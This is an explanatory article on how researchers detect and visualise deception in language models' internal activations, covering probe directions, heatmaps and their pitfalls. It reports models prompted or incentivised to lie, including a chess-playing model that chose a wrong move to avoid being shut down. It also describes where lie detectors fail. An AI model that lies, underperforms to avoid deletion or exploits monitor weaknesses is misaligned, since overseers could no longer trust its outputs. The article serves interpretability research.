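# Visualising a language model's internal activity during deceptive outputs

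## What is recorded when a model lies, and how it becomes a picture

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time by calculating what is likely to come next. Each step produces a large set of intermediate numbers, which anyone who runs the model on their own machines can save. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use these recordings to examine cases where a model writes something false although it has the information to get it right. Even a short answer produces too many numbers to read, so researchers draw them as coloured text, grids of cells, points on a chart, paths or lists of decoded words. The conclusions a figure can support depend on which numbers went into it and on how the researchers decided that the model was lying.

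### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models process text as tokens. A token is a common word, a fragment of a rarer word, a punctuation mark, or a special marker that separates the user's turn from the model's. "What is the capital of Australia?" is about seven tokens. For each token, the model has a list of numbers called an activation, which it updates in a fixed series of steps called layers. Almost all current language models use this design, which is called the transformer.

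Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, write the work of one layer as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the token's activation after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention module, and m(l) is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each token on its own). Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the question mark can carry information about Australia or, if the prompt contains an instruction to lie, about that instruction. Each attention module consists of many heads that run in parallel. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small open model from Meta on which Huan and colleagues did most of their work, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024 heads.

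Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, and the running sum is called the residual stream. An activation from layer 5 therefore contains as many numbers as one from layer 30, so both can be plotted on the same axes, though the number at a given position may not mean the same thing in both layers. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

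### One direction out of 4,096

An activation in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, which is too many to draw. Researchers usually pick a direction in that space, also a list of 4,096 numbers, that they hope represents a property such as deception. They then measure how far each activation extends along that direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This is called a dot product, or projection.

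Suppose activations have only two dimensions and the deception direction is (0.6, 0.8). A token with activation (3, 1) projects to 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and one at (−2, −1) projects to −2.0. On a scale from green to red, the first token is red and the second is green. A third token at (−1, 4) projects to −0.6 + 3.2 = 2.6, so it is the same red as the first, although their activations are far apart. The picture does not show any difference at right angles to the chosen direction.

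Researchers often subtract an average from the projection or rescale it, and the result is the token's deception score. They compute the direction, by one of several methods, from examples they have sorted into honest and deceptive. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the direction represents deception, so the label is only as reliable as the sorting.

A picture leaves out much of what is recorded. A 100-token answer from Llama-3.1-8B yields about 13.1 million activation values (100 tokens × 32 layers × 4,096 dimensions), counting only the residual stream after each layer and not the separate outputs of the heads and MLPs.

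| What one draws for a 100-token answer | Numbers in the picture |
|---|---|
| The full recording, if anyone could draw it | 13,107,200 |
| Layer-by-token scan (one score per token per layer) | 3,200 |
| Token heatmap (one score per token) | 100 |
| Path of a single token across layers, in two dimensions | 64 |
| Scatter plot (the whole answer as one point) | 2 |

The scan reduces every 4,096 numbers to one, although it looks like the most complete of these. If deception lies along one direction, the projection keeps the relevant part and drops the topic, the grammar and everything else in the model's activity. The scan will show colours even if deception does not lie along one direction, but they may not reliably indicate deception.

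### A false answer is not yet a lie

Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia. The answer is false, but the text doesn't show why the model gave it. The model may have made an error because it learned the wrong fact in training, or because the question concerns something that happened after its training data ends. It may have had no relevant information and invented a plausible answer, which is what hallucination usually means. Or it may have had "Canberra" available and written "Sydney" anyway.

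Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) distinguish truthful models from honest ones in *Representation Engineering*, which introduced many of these pictures. A truthful model avoids false statements, while an honest model asserts what it believes to be true and can therefore be wrong. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, accordingly define lying as asserting something one believes to be false.

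"Belief" is an awkward word for a language model, but in practice it means the answer the model gives reliably when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a different one. To establish this answer in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers to each question under a plain helpful-assistant prompt and dropped every question on which the assistant disagreed with the facts.

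*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on "strategic deception", which is narrower than lying. The paper uses the term only for systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A model trained to give a wrong answer whenever the user's name is Alice may have no such aim. The paper compares cases like this to an opossum playing dead, rather than to a poker player who bluffs because of what the opponent will think.

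The definitions disagree about role-play, since an actor on stage says false things without trying to fool anybody. Smith and colleagues take an example from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, in which the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its own rigid posture, and then assured the President that all was well. The reply is dishonest under the benchmark's rules, but Smith and colleagues doubt that it really was, since the model seems to have treated the prompt as a fiction exercise. When they asked the model to guess the job of whoever had written such prompts, it very often answered "AI safety researcher".

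In a contrasting case, a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) identified Gemini as Qwen, a model from another company, and they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the claim. They interpret this as the prompt changing what the model believes, which would make "I am Qwen" false but sincere.

Von Klinski and colleagues define lying differently. They had models play flat-earthers, medieval physicians and party members from Orwell's *1984*, and they count an in-character falsehood as a lie whenever it contradicts the default assistant's answer. They do this because the reader sees the same false content whatever produced it. That seems a defensible choice for a safety monitor, but a cluster of points marked "lie" in one study can then consist of cases that another research group would not call deception.

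### How researchers get a model to lie

The simplest way to make a model lie is to tell it to. Huan and colleagues used prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?", which produce what is called an instructed lie. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023), an early study of this kind, tried to rule out ignorance as the cause of false answers. It tested Llama-2-70b-chat only on true and false statements that a much smaller model from the same family had judged correctly with a probability above 0.85. The large model reached accuracies above 95% under honest prompts and often scored below 5% under the best lying prompts. A model that did not know the answers would score about 50%, so a score near zero is good evidence that the model distinguished true statements from false ones and gave the opposite answer. Getting these results took a good deal of prompt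 engineering, including writing the opening of the model's reply in advance.

In incentive-driven lies, the model is not told to lie but is given a role or goal that rewards lying. Zou and colleagues gave a model the role of a student who has thrown out the teacher's gradebook and must now report a grade of D−. When they asked what it would say if it had to avoid a bad grade, the model said it would claim a B+. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, told a model that it was a chess program that would be shut down and deleted if its rating passed 1,200, then asked for the move that forces mate in two. The model chose the wrong move and stuck to it when challenged.

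The distinction is less clear than the two names suggest. In another of their scenarios, the model speaks for a drug company that has recalled a painkiller over possible contamination. The prompt mentions a performance review, which is an incentive, but it also includes a manager who stresses that the model should talk about a packaging defect, which comes close to telling the model what to say.

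A third way to get a model to lie is to train it to do so. The difficulty is again knowing what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. For most of the existing trained models they surveyed, they found limited evidence that the model still held the true belief.

### What the label "deceptive" describes

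Every picture that compares honest with deceptive activity depends on labelled examples, and the labels can refer to different things. Zou and colleagues found their honesty direction by presenting true statements to the model under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest. The text in the "dishonest" half is therefore true, and only the prompt is deceptive. Campbell and colleagues prompted the model to lie and it did, so their label covers both the prompt and the output.

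When the prompt and the truth of the answer change together, it is hard to know which one a figure shows. In the main persona dataset of von Klinski and colleagues, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the plain one, so the system prompt alone is enough to identify the label. They therefore made a second version in which both true and false answers follow the persona prompt. Only the answers differ in this version, but the true ones are now text that the researchers inserted and that the model would probably not have written there.

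Hopkins and colleagues label lies by comparing a model's answers to the same question, asked first neutrally and then under pressure. They treat a contradiction as a candidate lie. Another model, GPT-5, then reviews the candidates with full information about each case. This review changed about 25% of the labels. If GPT-5 was right, a scatter plot coloured by the original labels would have had about one point in four in the wrong colour.

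Huan and colleagues offer the most explicit definition. P(truth) is the probability that the model assigns to all correct answers combined, averaged over a set of questions. Then

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 when asked plainly and 0.04 when told to lie, the first quantity is 0.05 and the second 0.96. Both are calculated by subtracting the probability of "Canberra" from 1. Only the prompt differs, so the "lying intent" is a property of the prompt. The formula doesn't measure whether the model knows the answer, so the questions have to be ones it does know. One experiment used only questions that the model rarely got wrong when asked plainly.

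The definition also counts any response other than a correct answer as a lie. This causes no problems while the model answers normally, but when researchers alter its internals, it may refuse or produce gibberish, and P(lying) would count both as lies. Huan and colleagues therefore switched to a graded score for those experiments, with 9 for a convincing lie, 6 for a weaker one and 3 for gibberish. A list of correct answers also can't capture a lie by omission, which misleads without stating anything false. In their example, a model says of a burnt cake that tastes bad, "It's quite an interesting flavor profile, isn't it?"

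### From recording to figure

However different they look, the figures in this field come out of the same sequence of choices.

1. Choose the examples. Huan and colleagues built 200 pairs of prompts, such as a request to describe the capital of France factually and a request to describe it but name Berlin.
2. Choose the tokens and layers. For their scans, Zou and colleagues took the first 40 tokens of the model's reply. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own detector on a single token, the marker that closes the model's turn, because it is identical in every answer.
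3. Reduce each activation to a few numbers, by projecting it onto a direction, by finding the axes along which the points vary most, or by decoding it into words.
4. Choose a scale. Scores of 2.0 and 2.6 are nearly the same red on a scale from −3 to 3. On a scale from 2.0 to 2.6 they sit at opposite ends.
5. Draw.

The second step deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Huan and colleagues averaged their per-token lying signal over layers 10 to 15, partly because in those layers the difference between the lying and truthful activations pointed in the expected direction for all 200 pairs, the same pairs they had used to compute the directions. This is a reasonable way to choose layers, but because it selects layers that separate those pairs cleanly, only new prompts can show whether the separation holds more generally.

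### Activity that accompanies a lie and activity that produces it

Even if all these choices are sound and the deceptive answers still appear in red, the picture shows only that the activity accompanies the lie. The activity may not help produce the lie, because the word "lie" in a prompt can leave a trace in the activations that has no effect on the answer. To find out, researchers have to change something inside the model. In ablation, they remove a component's output or set it to zero and see what happens to the answer. In activation patching, they replace an activation in one run with the matching activation from another, such as an honest run. In steering, they add a direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations while the model writes.

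Zou and colleagues note that reading a direction off a model's activations gives evidence only of correlation. Their example concerns utility, roughly how pleasant or unpleasant a situation is, rather than deception. They compared several methods of finding a utility direction, and logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, found the one that most accurately told high-utility scenarios from low ones. A heatmap of that direction would have shown the difference clearly, yet strengthening or suppressing the direction changed the model's behaviour little or not at all.

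## How a deception direction is computed

Most pictures of deceptive activity colour or plot a projection onto a direction in activation space, so their meaning depends on that direction. Methods for computing it sometimes give different results, but all assume that the model stores a concept such as honesty along a direction. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, call this the linear representation hypothesis. They found much stronger evidence that some concepts are stored this way than that all are.

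### Linear artificial tomography

Zou and colleagues named their method linear artificial tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain scans. To find an honesty direction, they proceed as follows.

1. Write pairs of prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other replaces "an honest" with "a dishonest". The same true statement follows in both, as if the model had written it.
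2. Cut the statement short after its first token, then after its second, and so on, each time recording the activation at the last remaining token. An eight-token statement gives eight pairs of activations per layer. The reasoning is that a model has to be honest or dishonest anew with every token it writes. (Each token draws only on earlier ones, so a single pass over the whole statement gives the same numbers.)
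3. Subtract the dishonest activation from the honest one in each pair. Both contain the same statement, so most of what concerns its topic and grammar should cancel.
4. Reverse the sign of every other difference.
5. Run principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and keep the first. Zou and colleagues call it the reading vector.
6. Score any new activation by its dot product with the reading vector.

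The inputs to the PCA are (−1)^i (A⁺ᵢ − A⁻ᵢ), where A⁺ᵢ and A⁻ᵢ are the honest and dishonest activations of pair i. The sign alternates because PCA normally starts by subtracting the average of its inputs, which would remove what the differences have in common. Suppose four pairs give the differences (3, 1), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, −1), where the shared 3 is the effect of the instruction. Subtracting the average, (3, 0), removes that effect, and PCA returns (0, 1), which is only variation from pair to pair. With the second and fourth differences reversed, the inputs are (3, 1), (−3, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1). Their average is (0, 0), they spread most along the horizontal axis, and PCA returns (1, 0).

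Zou and colleagues repeat this at every layer, so a layer-by-token scan uses a different direction in each row. They report that 5 to 128 pairs are usually enough. On new examples, their honesty vector distinguished the two instructions with over 90% accuracy. Since the statements are true under both instructions, that figure measures how well the vector detects an instruction to be dishonest.

### Difference of means and logistic regression

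A simpler method averages the activations in each group and subtracts:

d = μ(deceptive) − μ(honest)

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the same formula for true and false statements and called the result a mass-mean probe. When the examples come in pairs, d is the average of the pairwise differences, or its negative if the subtraction is reversed. LAT uses the same differences, and in the example above both methods give the horizontal axis. But if the four differences were (1, 3), (1, 3), (1, −3) and (1, −3), their average would still lie along the horizontal axis, while LAT would return the vertical one. The vertical components are larger than the horizontal ones, but they cancel in the average.

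Logistic regression instead trains a classifier to estimate the probability that an activation x comes from a deceptive example:

P(deceptive | x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, and w is then used as the direction. Researchers usually add a penalty on the length of w because activations have so many dimensions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares both estimators on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 306 true facts, each under an honest and a deceptive system prompt. That gives at most 612 examples in 4,096 dimensions. A linear classifier can separate almost any labelling of so few points, including a random one, so perfect separation of the training examples is no evidence that the model represents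 deception. With so few points, many directions also separate the examples, and the penalty determines which one training produces.

### An example in which the two disagree

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. Honest examples centre on (0, 0), and an equal number of deceptive ones centre on (1, 0). Within each group both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, so when x₁ is high for some unrelated reason, x₂ tends to be high too:

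Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

The difference of means is (1, 0). If both groups form bell-shaped clouds, the most accurate linear classifier points along

Σ⁻¹(1, 0) = (1, −0.8) / 0.36

Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression gives this direction when the two groups have the same covariance and the data are unlimited. The direction has a weight of −0.8 on x₂, even though x₂ has the same average in both groups.

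The weight is there because x₂ measures some of the noise in x₁. Subtracting 0.8 × x₂ cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.36 and leaves the gap between the groups at 1. Accuracy rises from about 69% to about 80%. The cost appears when somebody draws the scores:

| Activation (x₁, x₂) | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the honest average | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0), the deceptive average | 1 | 1 |
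| (0, −1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.2 |

If scores above 0.5 are coloured red and the rest green, the token at (0, −1) is green in a picture based on the difference of means and red in one based on the classifier. This token differs from the honest average only in x₂. The red is reasonable, because an activation at (0, −1) has about a 70% chance of coming from a deceptive example in this data. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that x₂ carries information about deception.

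Neuroscientists encountered this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed converting a classifier's weights into what they called an activation pattern, which describes how the recorded signals change with what the classifier predicts. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging paper, uses an extreme example to show why this conversion is needed. One input is the target minus some noise, and another is the noise alone. Their sum equals the target, so both get a weight of 1, even though the noise is unrelated to the target.

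*Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* gives the conversion as multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data, then dividing by the variance of the decoded quantity. In the two-coordinate example, the gap between the groups adds 0.25 to the variance of x₁, so the covariance of all the data is [[1.25, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. Multiplying this matrix by the weights (1, −0.8) gives (0.61, 0). Dividing by 0.61, the variance of the classifier's scores, gives (1, 0), which is the difference of means.

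A classifier direction is therefore useful for sorting examples but doesn't show well where the groups differ. Its extra accuracy also depends on the noise behaving the same way in new text. If x₁ and x₂ were no longer correlated there, the classifier's accuracy would fall to about 65%, while the difference of means would stay at 69%. The weakness of the difference of means is that it includes every average difference between the groups. If the deceptive answers are also longer or more hesitant, the direction will reflect length and hesitation too.

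Bajwa and Poesio found that, on real activations, logistic regression was modestly better at detecting deception in unfamiliar data. The estimator that detects deception best may not be the best at changing a model's behaviour, which has to be tested with interventions.

### Zero, scale and sign

A projection has no natural zero, so a token's score and colour depend on which average the researchers subtract. The token from the previous section projected to 2.6. If the training activations have an average projection of 2.0 and the researchers subtract that, the token scores 0.6 and appears faint red. If they instead subtract an average of 3.0 from other texts, the same token scores −0.4 and appears green.

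Common accuracy statistics don't reveal how scores were centred or scaled. Bajwa and Poesio evaluate their directions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0 is a complete reversal of the order. They prefer AUROC because a fixed threshold would not be comparable between estimators, since their logistic-regression scores centre on zero and the raw mass-mean scores do not. Adding a constant to every score, or doubling every score, doesn't change the AUROC but can change every colour in a heatmap. A direction with an excellent AUROC can therefore produce a heatmap that colours all the honest text red.

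Researchers may also rescale the activations before computing the direction. For logistic regression, Bajwa and Poesio rescaled each of the 4,096 dimensions to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which keeps dimensions with large values from dominating the fit. Rescaling changes the direction, because a weight of 2 on a rescaled dimension whose original standard deviation was 10 is equivalent to a weight of 0.2 on the raw activations. Anyone visualising activations from new text has to apply the scaling from the training data, or the weights won't match the numbers they multiply. Bajwa and Poesio do this, as do Zou and colleagues.

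The sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If points spread most along v, they spread just as much along −v, and the software may return either. Zou and colleagues choose the sign by checking which one puts labelled examples on the correct side, so the method they describe as unsupervised does use labels at this step. Their vector points towards honesty, and they negate the scores to make a lie detector. With the wrong sign, the red and green tokens in the figure would swap colours. The other two estimators avoid this problem because they use the labels from the start.

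### Which tokens to train on

Bajwa and Poesio's system prompts contain the word "honest" or "deceptive", so a classifier trained on those tokens could learn to detect the word itself. They therefore train only on the statement that follows, and cut its last five words so that it could still end truthfully or falsely. In their example about Pluto, this leaves 7 of 56 tokens. Excluding the prompt tokens removes the most obvious shortcut, but attention can still carry information about the word "deceptive" into those 7 tokens.

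Marks and Tegmark studied single statements, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and first looked for where the model stores whether a statement is true. They replaced activations one at a time with those from a matching true statement about Toronto, and checked whether this made the model more likely to label the Chicago statement true. The replacement had a strong effect at the end of the statement and at the full stop after it. They chose the full stop because the main principal components at the last word sometimes grouped statements by that word, so that true and false statements ending in "China" formed one cluster.

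Zou and colleagues used yet another position to find a direction for the truth of an answer rather than for honest behaviour. They gave the model a question and an answer, followed by "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is", and recorded the activation at the final "is", just before the model would give its assessment.

The choice of which tokens to score can matter as much as the estimator. On deception data unlike their training set, Bajwa and Poesio's logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.722 when they averaged scores over all the selected tokens, and 0.571 when they used only the last. For sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false belief, the last token alone worked better. The sycophantic and candid replies in that dataset were nearly identical until the final word, so averaging diluted the difference.

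### Different contrasts give different directions

All of these calculations subtract one group from another, and several different pairs of groups can be labelled "honest" and "deceptive". In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) computed three directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all by difference of means, and used them as the axes of a single plot.

| Direction | Groups compared | What else could differ between them |
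|---|---|---|
| True–false | True statements and false ones | How predictable the wording is |
| Honest–lie | Trials in which the model obeys an instruction to be honest, and trials in which it obeys one to lie | The words of the prompt |
| Lie success–fail | Trials with an instruction to lie in which the model lies, and those in which it fails to | How hard the question is, or how the instruction puts it |

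The last column lists possible confounds, which Yang and colleagues did not measure. Of the three contrasts, success–fail comes closest to isolating the act of lying, since every prompt in it asks for a lie. However, it requires a model that fails to lie fairly often, and those failures may not be a random sample.

A direction computed from one kind of contrast can perform poorly on another. Bajwa and Poesio computed directions from identical text under honest and deceptive system prompts. They tested them on AI Liar, a set of 54 examples in which the honest and deceptive versions share the same answer, and only the background information in the system prompt makes it a lie. The best direction reached an AUROC of 0.992. On a second test set, Roleplaying, which pairs the same prompt with an honest and a deceptive answer, the best AUROC was 0.706.

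This is to be expected if the direction mostly reflects the situation described in the prompt, but that can't be the whole explanation. Bajwa and Poesio note that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reached 0.964 on Roleplaying with the same kind of training data and a 70-billion-parameter model, nearly nine times as large. Perhaps larger models represent the two kinds of deception more similarly.

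### Truth directions and the word "not"

Much of what researchers know about such failures comes from work on true and false statements. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network on a language model's activations, and it told true statements from false ones with high accuracy. All their statements were affirmative, and the classifier failed when Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested it on statements containing "not". They concluded that it had learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training data but not beyond it, as *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) recounts.

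Marks and Tegmark identified text probability as a candidate for that feature. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. Truth and text probability had a correlation of 0.85 across their affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 across the negated versions. A direction that represented whether two words belong together would therefore separate true from false affirmative statements, but it would put the negated ones in the wrong order.

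Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth directions only track how probable a text is. They trained probes on text that was neither true nor false but ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did well on some datasets, such as Spanish translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide, but worse than chance where the two diverge. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred better, especially in larger models and when the training data included opposites such as "larger than" and "smaller than". So the models seem to represent something beyond plausibility. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that with simple, uncontroversial statements they can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed".

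Their scatter plots for Llama-2-13B also showed a puzzling change across layers. The axis separating true from false statements about cities and the axis for the negated versions pointed in opposite directions in early layers, were at right angles around layer 12, and lined up in later layers.

Bürger and colleagues offer an account that fits this. They model the activation of a statement on topic i as

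a ≈ μᵢ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μᵢ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements, but for negated ones it points the other way.

For affirmative statements, the step from false to true is then 2(t_G + t_P), and for negated ones 2(t_G − t_P). A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns something close to t_G + t_P. How well it works on negated ones depends on

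(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G and t_P are equally long, this is zero and the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the probe labels the true ones false and the false ones true. The sequence in Llama-2-13B is consistent with t_P being longer in early layers and t_G being longer in later ones.

The remedy is to train on both affirmative and negated statements and estimate the two directions together. In LLaMA3-8B at layer 12, t_G separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. Along t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They stress that truth occupies at least two dimensions, so other types of statement might reveal more dimensions.

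These directions can have the same problem as classifier weights, depending on how they are fitted. Bürger and colleagues use least squares to predict the activations from the labels. With the two-coordinate data above and a single truth direction, this would give (1, 0). *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes their method with the regression reversed, predicting the labels y from the centred activations X. The formula is then (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which would give (1, −0.8) for the same data. Two figures that cite the same method could therefore show different kinds of direction.

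Bürger and colleagues also tested their directions on lies. They gave LLaMA3-8B-Instruct 52 role-play prompts, half with an incentive to lie, such as an estate agent who needs a sale and knows about hidden termites. A classifier based on t_G, with an adjustment for polarity, was trained only on simple factual statements. It distinguished lies from truthful replies with 94% accuracy, against 79% for ordinary logistic regression. The result is encouraging, but one of the authors labelled the 208 replies by hand, and the test covers only the 104 that were clearly truthful or clearly lies.

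In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to truth directions when the prompt tells the model to lie. They had models judge statements "True" or "False" under truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts, then trained both logistic regression and Bürger and colleagues' method to predict the answer that the prompt called for. Both methods worked under all three prompts and carried over to sentences with "and" and "or", though logistic regression was erratic from layer to layer in Gemma-2-9B. When told to answer incorrectly, Llama-3.1-8B still gave the right answer to 10% of the affirmative statements and 32% of the negated ones. Labelling every answer under a deceptive prompt as a lie will therefore mislabel more of the negated statements.

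An instruction to lie can also reverse the truth direction, much as "not" does. Yang and colleagues computed this direction separately under honest and lying prompts. The two directions were roughly parallel in the earlier layers, where true and false statements first separate, then at right angles further on, and nearly opposite by the later layers. If a researcher colours a lying model's activity using the honest-prompt direction from one of those late layers, true statements will get the colour meant for false ones.

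## Heatmaps and line charts of deception scores over tokens

A deception direction gives every token a score at every layer, and the most direct way to plot these scores is in reading order. A token heatmap prints the text and colours each token by its score. A line chart plots the scores over tokens or over the turns of a conversation, and a layer-by-token scan is a grid with one row per layer. A good direction isn't enough to ensure that these figures show where a model lies, as they appear to. They also depend on several choices researchers make when turning scores into colours, which are often not visible in the figure.

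### From score to colour

Most per-token scores come from a formula like this one:

s(t) = (1/n) Σ h(t, l)·v(l)

Here h(t, l) is the activation of token t after layer l, v(l) is the direction computed for that layer, and the sum runs over n chosen layers. Huan and colleagues' "lying signal" is an average of this kind over layers 10 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zou and colleagues add up the negated honesty scores from the middle 20 layers of their model. Bajwa and Poesio use layer 12 alone. A layer-by-token scan colours each layer's score separately, without averaging.

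Averaging gives more weight to the layers with the largest scores, which may not be the most informative ones. Suppose scores average zero in two layers but typically vary by 0.2 in one and by 2 in the other. A token that scores 0.4 in the first layer and −1 in the second has an average of −0.3 and appears green. If the researchers divide each score by its layer's typical variation before averaging, the two scores become 2 and −0.5, the average is 0.75, and the token appears red.

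Researchers also choose which tokens to colour. Bajwa and Poesio call this selection the detection mask, and for deception it covers only the assistant's words. They also leave out the template markers that separate the turns of a chat. In their data on high-stakes situations, such as a dam that might fail, these markers made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and were the same in both classes, so they diluted the average. But a heatmap of the reply alone also leaves out the markers between the question and the reply, and Huan and colleagues' interventions suggest that these matter for instructed lies.

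The colour on a false word reflects how the model processes that word after choosing it. Readers can easily mistake it for activity involved in choosing the word, but any such activity appears one token earlier. For example, if the model writes "The capital is Sydney", it chooses "Sydney" from the activation at "is". The activation at "Sydney" exists only after the model has chosen that word and read it back in as input.

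### The same scores on three scales

Suppose a model writes two sentences of five tokens each. The tokens in the deceptive sentence score 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.6 and 2.2, and those in the honest one score 1.8, 2.0, 1.9, 2.3 and 2.0. A researcher could scale each sentence separately, so that its lowest score is 0 (green) and its highest is 1 (red). Both sentences could also share one scale, from 1.8 to 2.6. Or the researcher could collect scores from ordinary control text, find a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and plot each token's z-score, which is the number of standard deviations its score is above or below that mean.

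| Token | Deceptive, own scale | Honest, own scale | Deceptive, common scale | Honest, common scale | Deceptive, z-score | Honest, z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
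| Average | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.0 |

With separate scales, the fourth token of each sentence is bright red, and the honest sentence is slightly redder on average. Anyone who saw only the deceptive sentence would think that the red token marked the lie. The common scale correctly makes the deceptive sentence redder on average, but it still stretches a small range of scores from pure green to pure red, because its ends are the lowest and highest of these ten scores.

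If the z-scores were plotted on a colour scale from −3 to 3, every token in both sentences would be pale. If the control scores follow a bell curve, about 11.5% of ordinary tokens score above 1.2, the highest value in the deceptive sentence. If tokens were also independent of one another, about 46% of ordinary five-token sentences would contain at least one token that high, so a single token at 1.2 is weak evidence of deception. The 46% is only a rough figure because tokens aren't actually independent.

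If the two sentences consist of the same words, it is better to subtract the scores token by token. The differences are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.2. None is negative, which suggests a slight overall shift in the deceptive sentence. They give little reason to single out the fourth token, which scores high in both versions, probably because of the word itself.

### Zou and colleagues' honesty scans

The scans that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 are an early example of the layer-by-token format. They show activity in Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, a version of an open chat model tuned to refuse less. The researchers derived the directions from prompts that told the model to be honest or dishonest, and at each layer they scored all the tokens with the same direction. The scenarios in the scans contained an incentive to lie but no instruction to, so the figure tests whether the directions carry over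 to a new situation. The model admitted to copying other people's homework in one scenario and denied killing a person in another, and the scan of the denial showed far more dishonest activity.

The contrast is suggestive, but the two replies differ in much more than honesty. One concerns homework and the other a killing, so a direction that responded to violence or serious wrongdoing could produce the same picture. Zou and colleagues built a similar indicator for immorality, and it responded to the words "use the gun" in a harmless reply. They suggest that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral behaviour and that the indicator may not reliably track intent.

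Zou and colleagues saw something similar in their token heatmap of the student who has thrown out the teacher's gradebook. In the honest reply, where the model says it would report the D−, the detector flagged the words "say that I did better", which describe a temptation the model goes on to reject. In the later reply, the model says it would claim a B+, calls this a lie, and adds that the grade isn't high enough to look suspicious, a remark the detector also flagged. Neither reply deceives the user, who asked what the model would tell the teacher and got a frank answer both times. Zou and colleagues conclude that the detector picks up activity associated with the act of lying as well as lies themselves.

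Later probes have the same weakness. Apollo Research lists honest confessions of earlier deception as a common cause of false positives in its probes, so a heatmap could be as red over a model's confession as over the lie itself.

Zou and colleagues also examined the probabilities behind one of the honest tokens. When the model wrote that it would report a D−, the probabilities were 11.3% for A, 11.6% for B, 37.3% for C and 39.8% for D. It wrote "D" because the researchers had it always pick the most likely token. If it had sampled in proportion to the probabilities, it would have named a better grade about 60% of the time. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can lean towards dishonesty without the final text showing it. If so, some red on an honest sentence might reflect a lie that the model nearly told. Testing this would require checking over many prompts whether the score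 rises with the probability of a false answer, and Zou and colleagues describe only two replies to one scenario.

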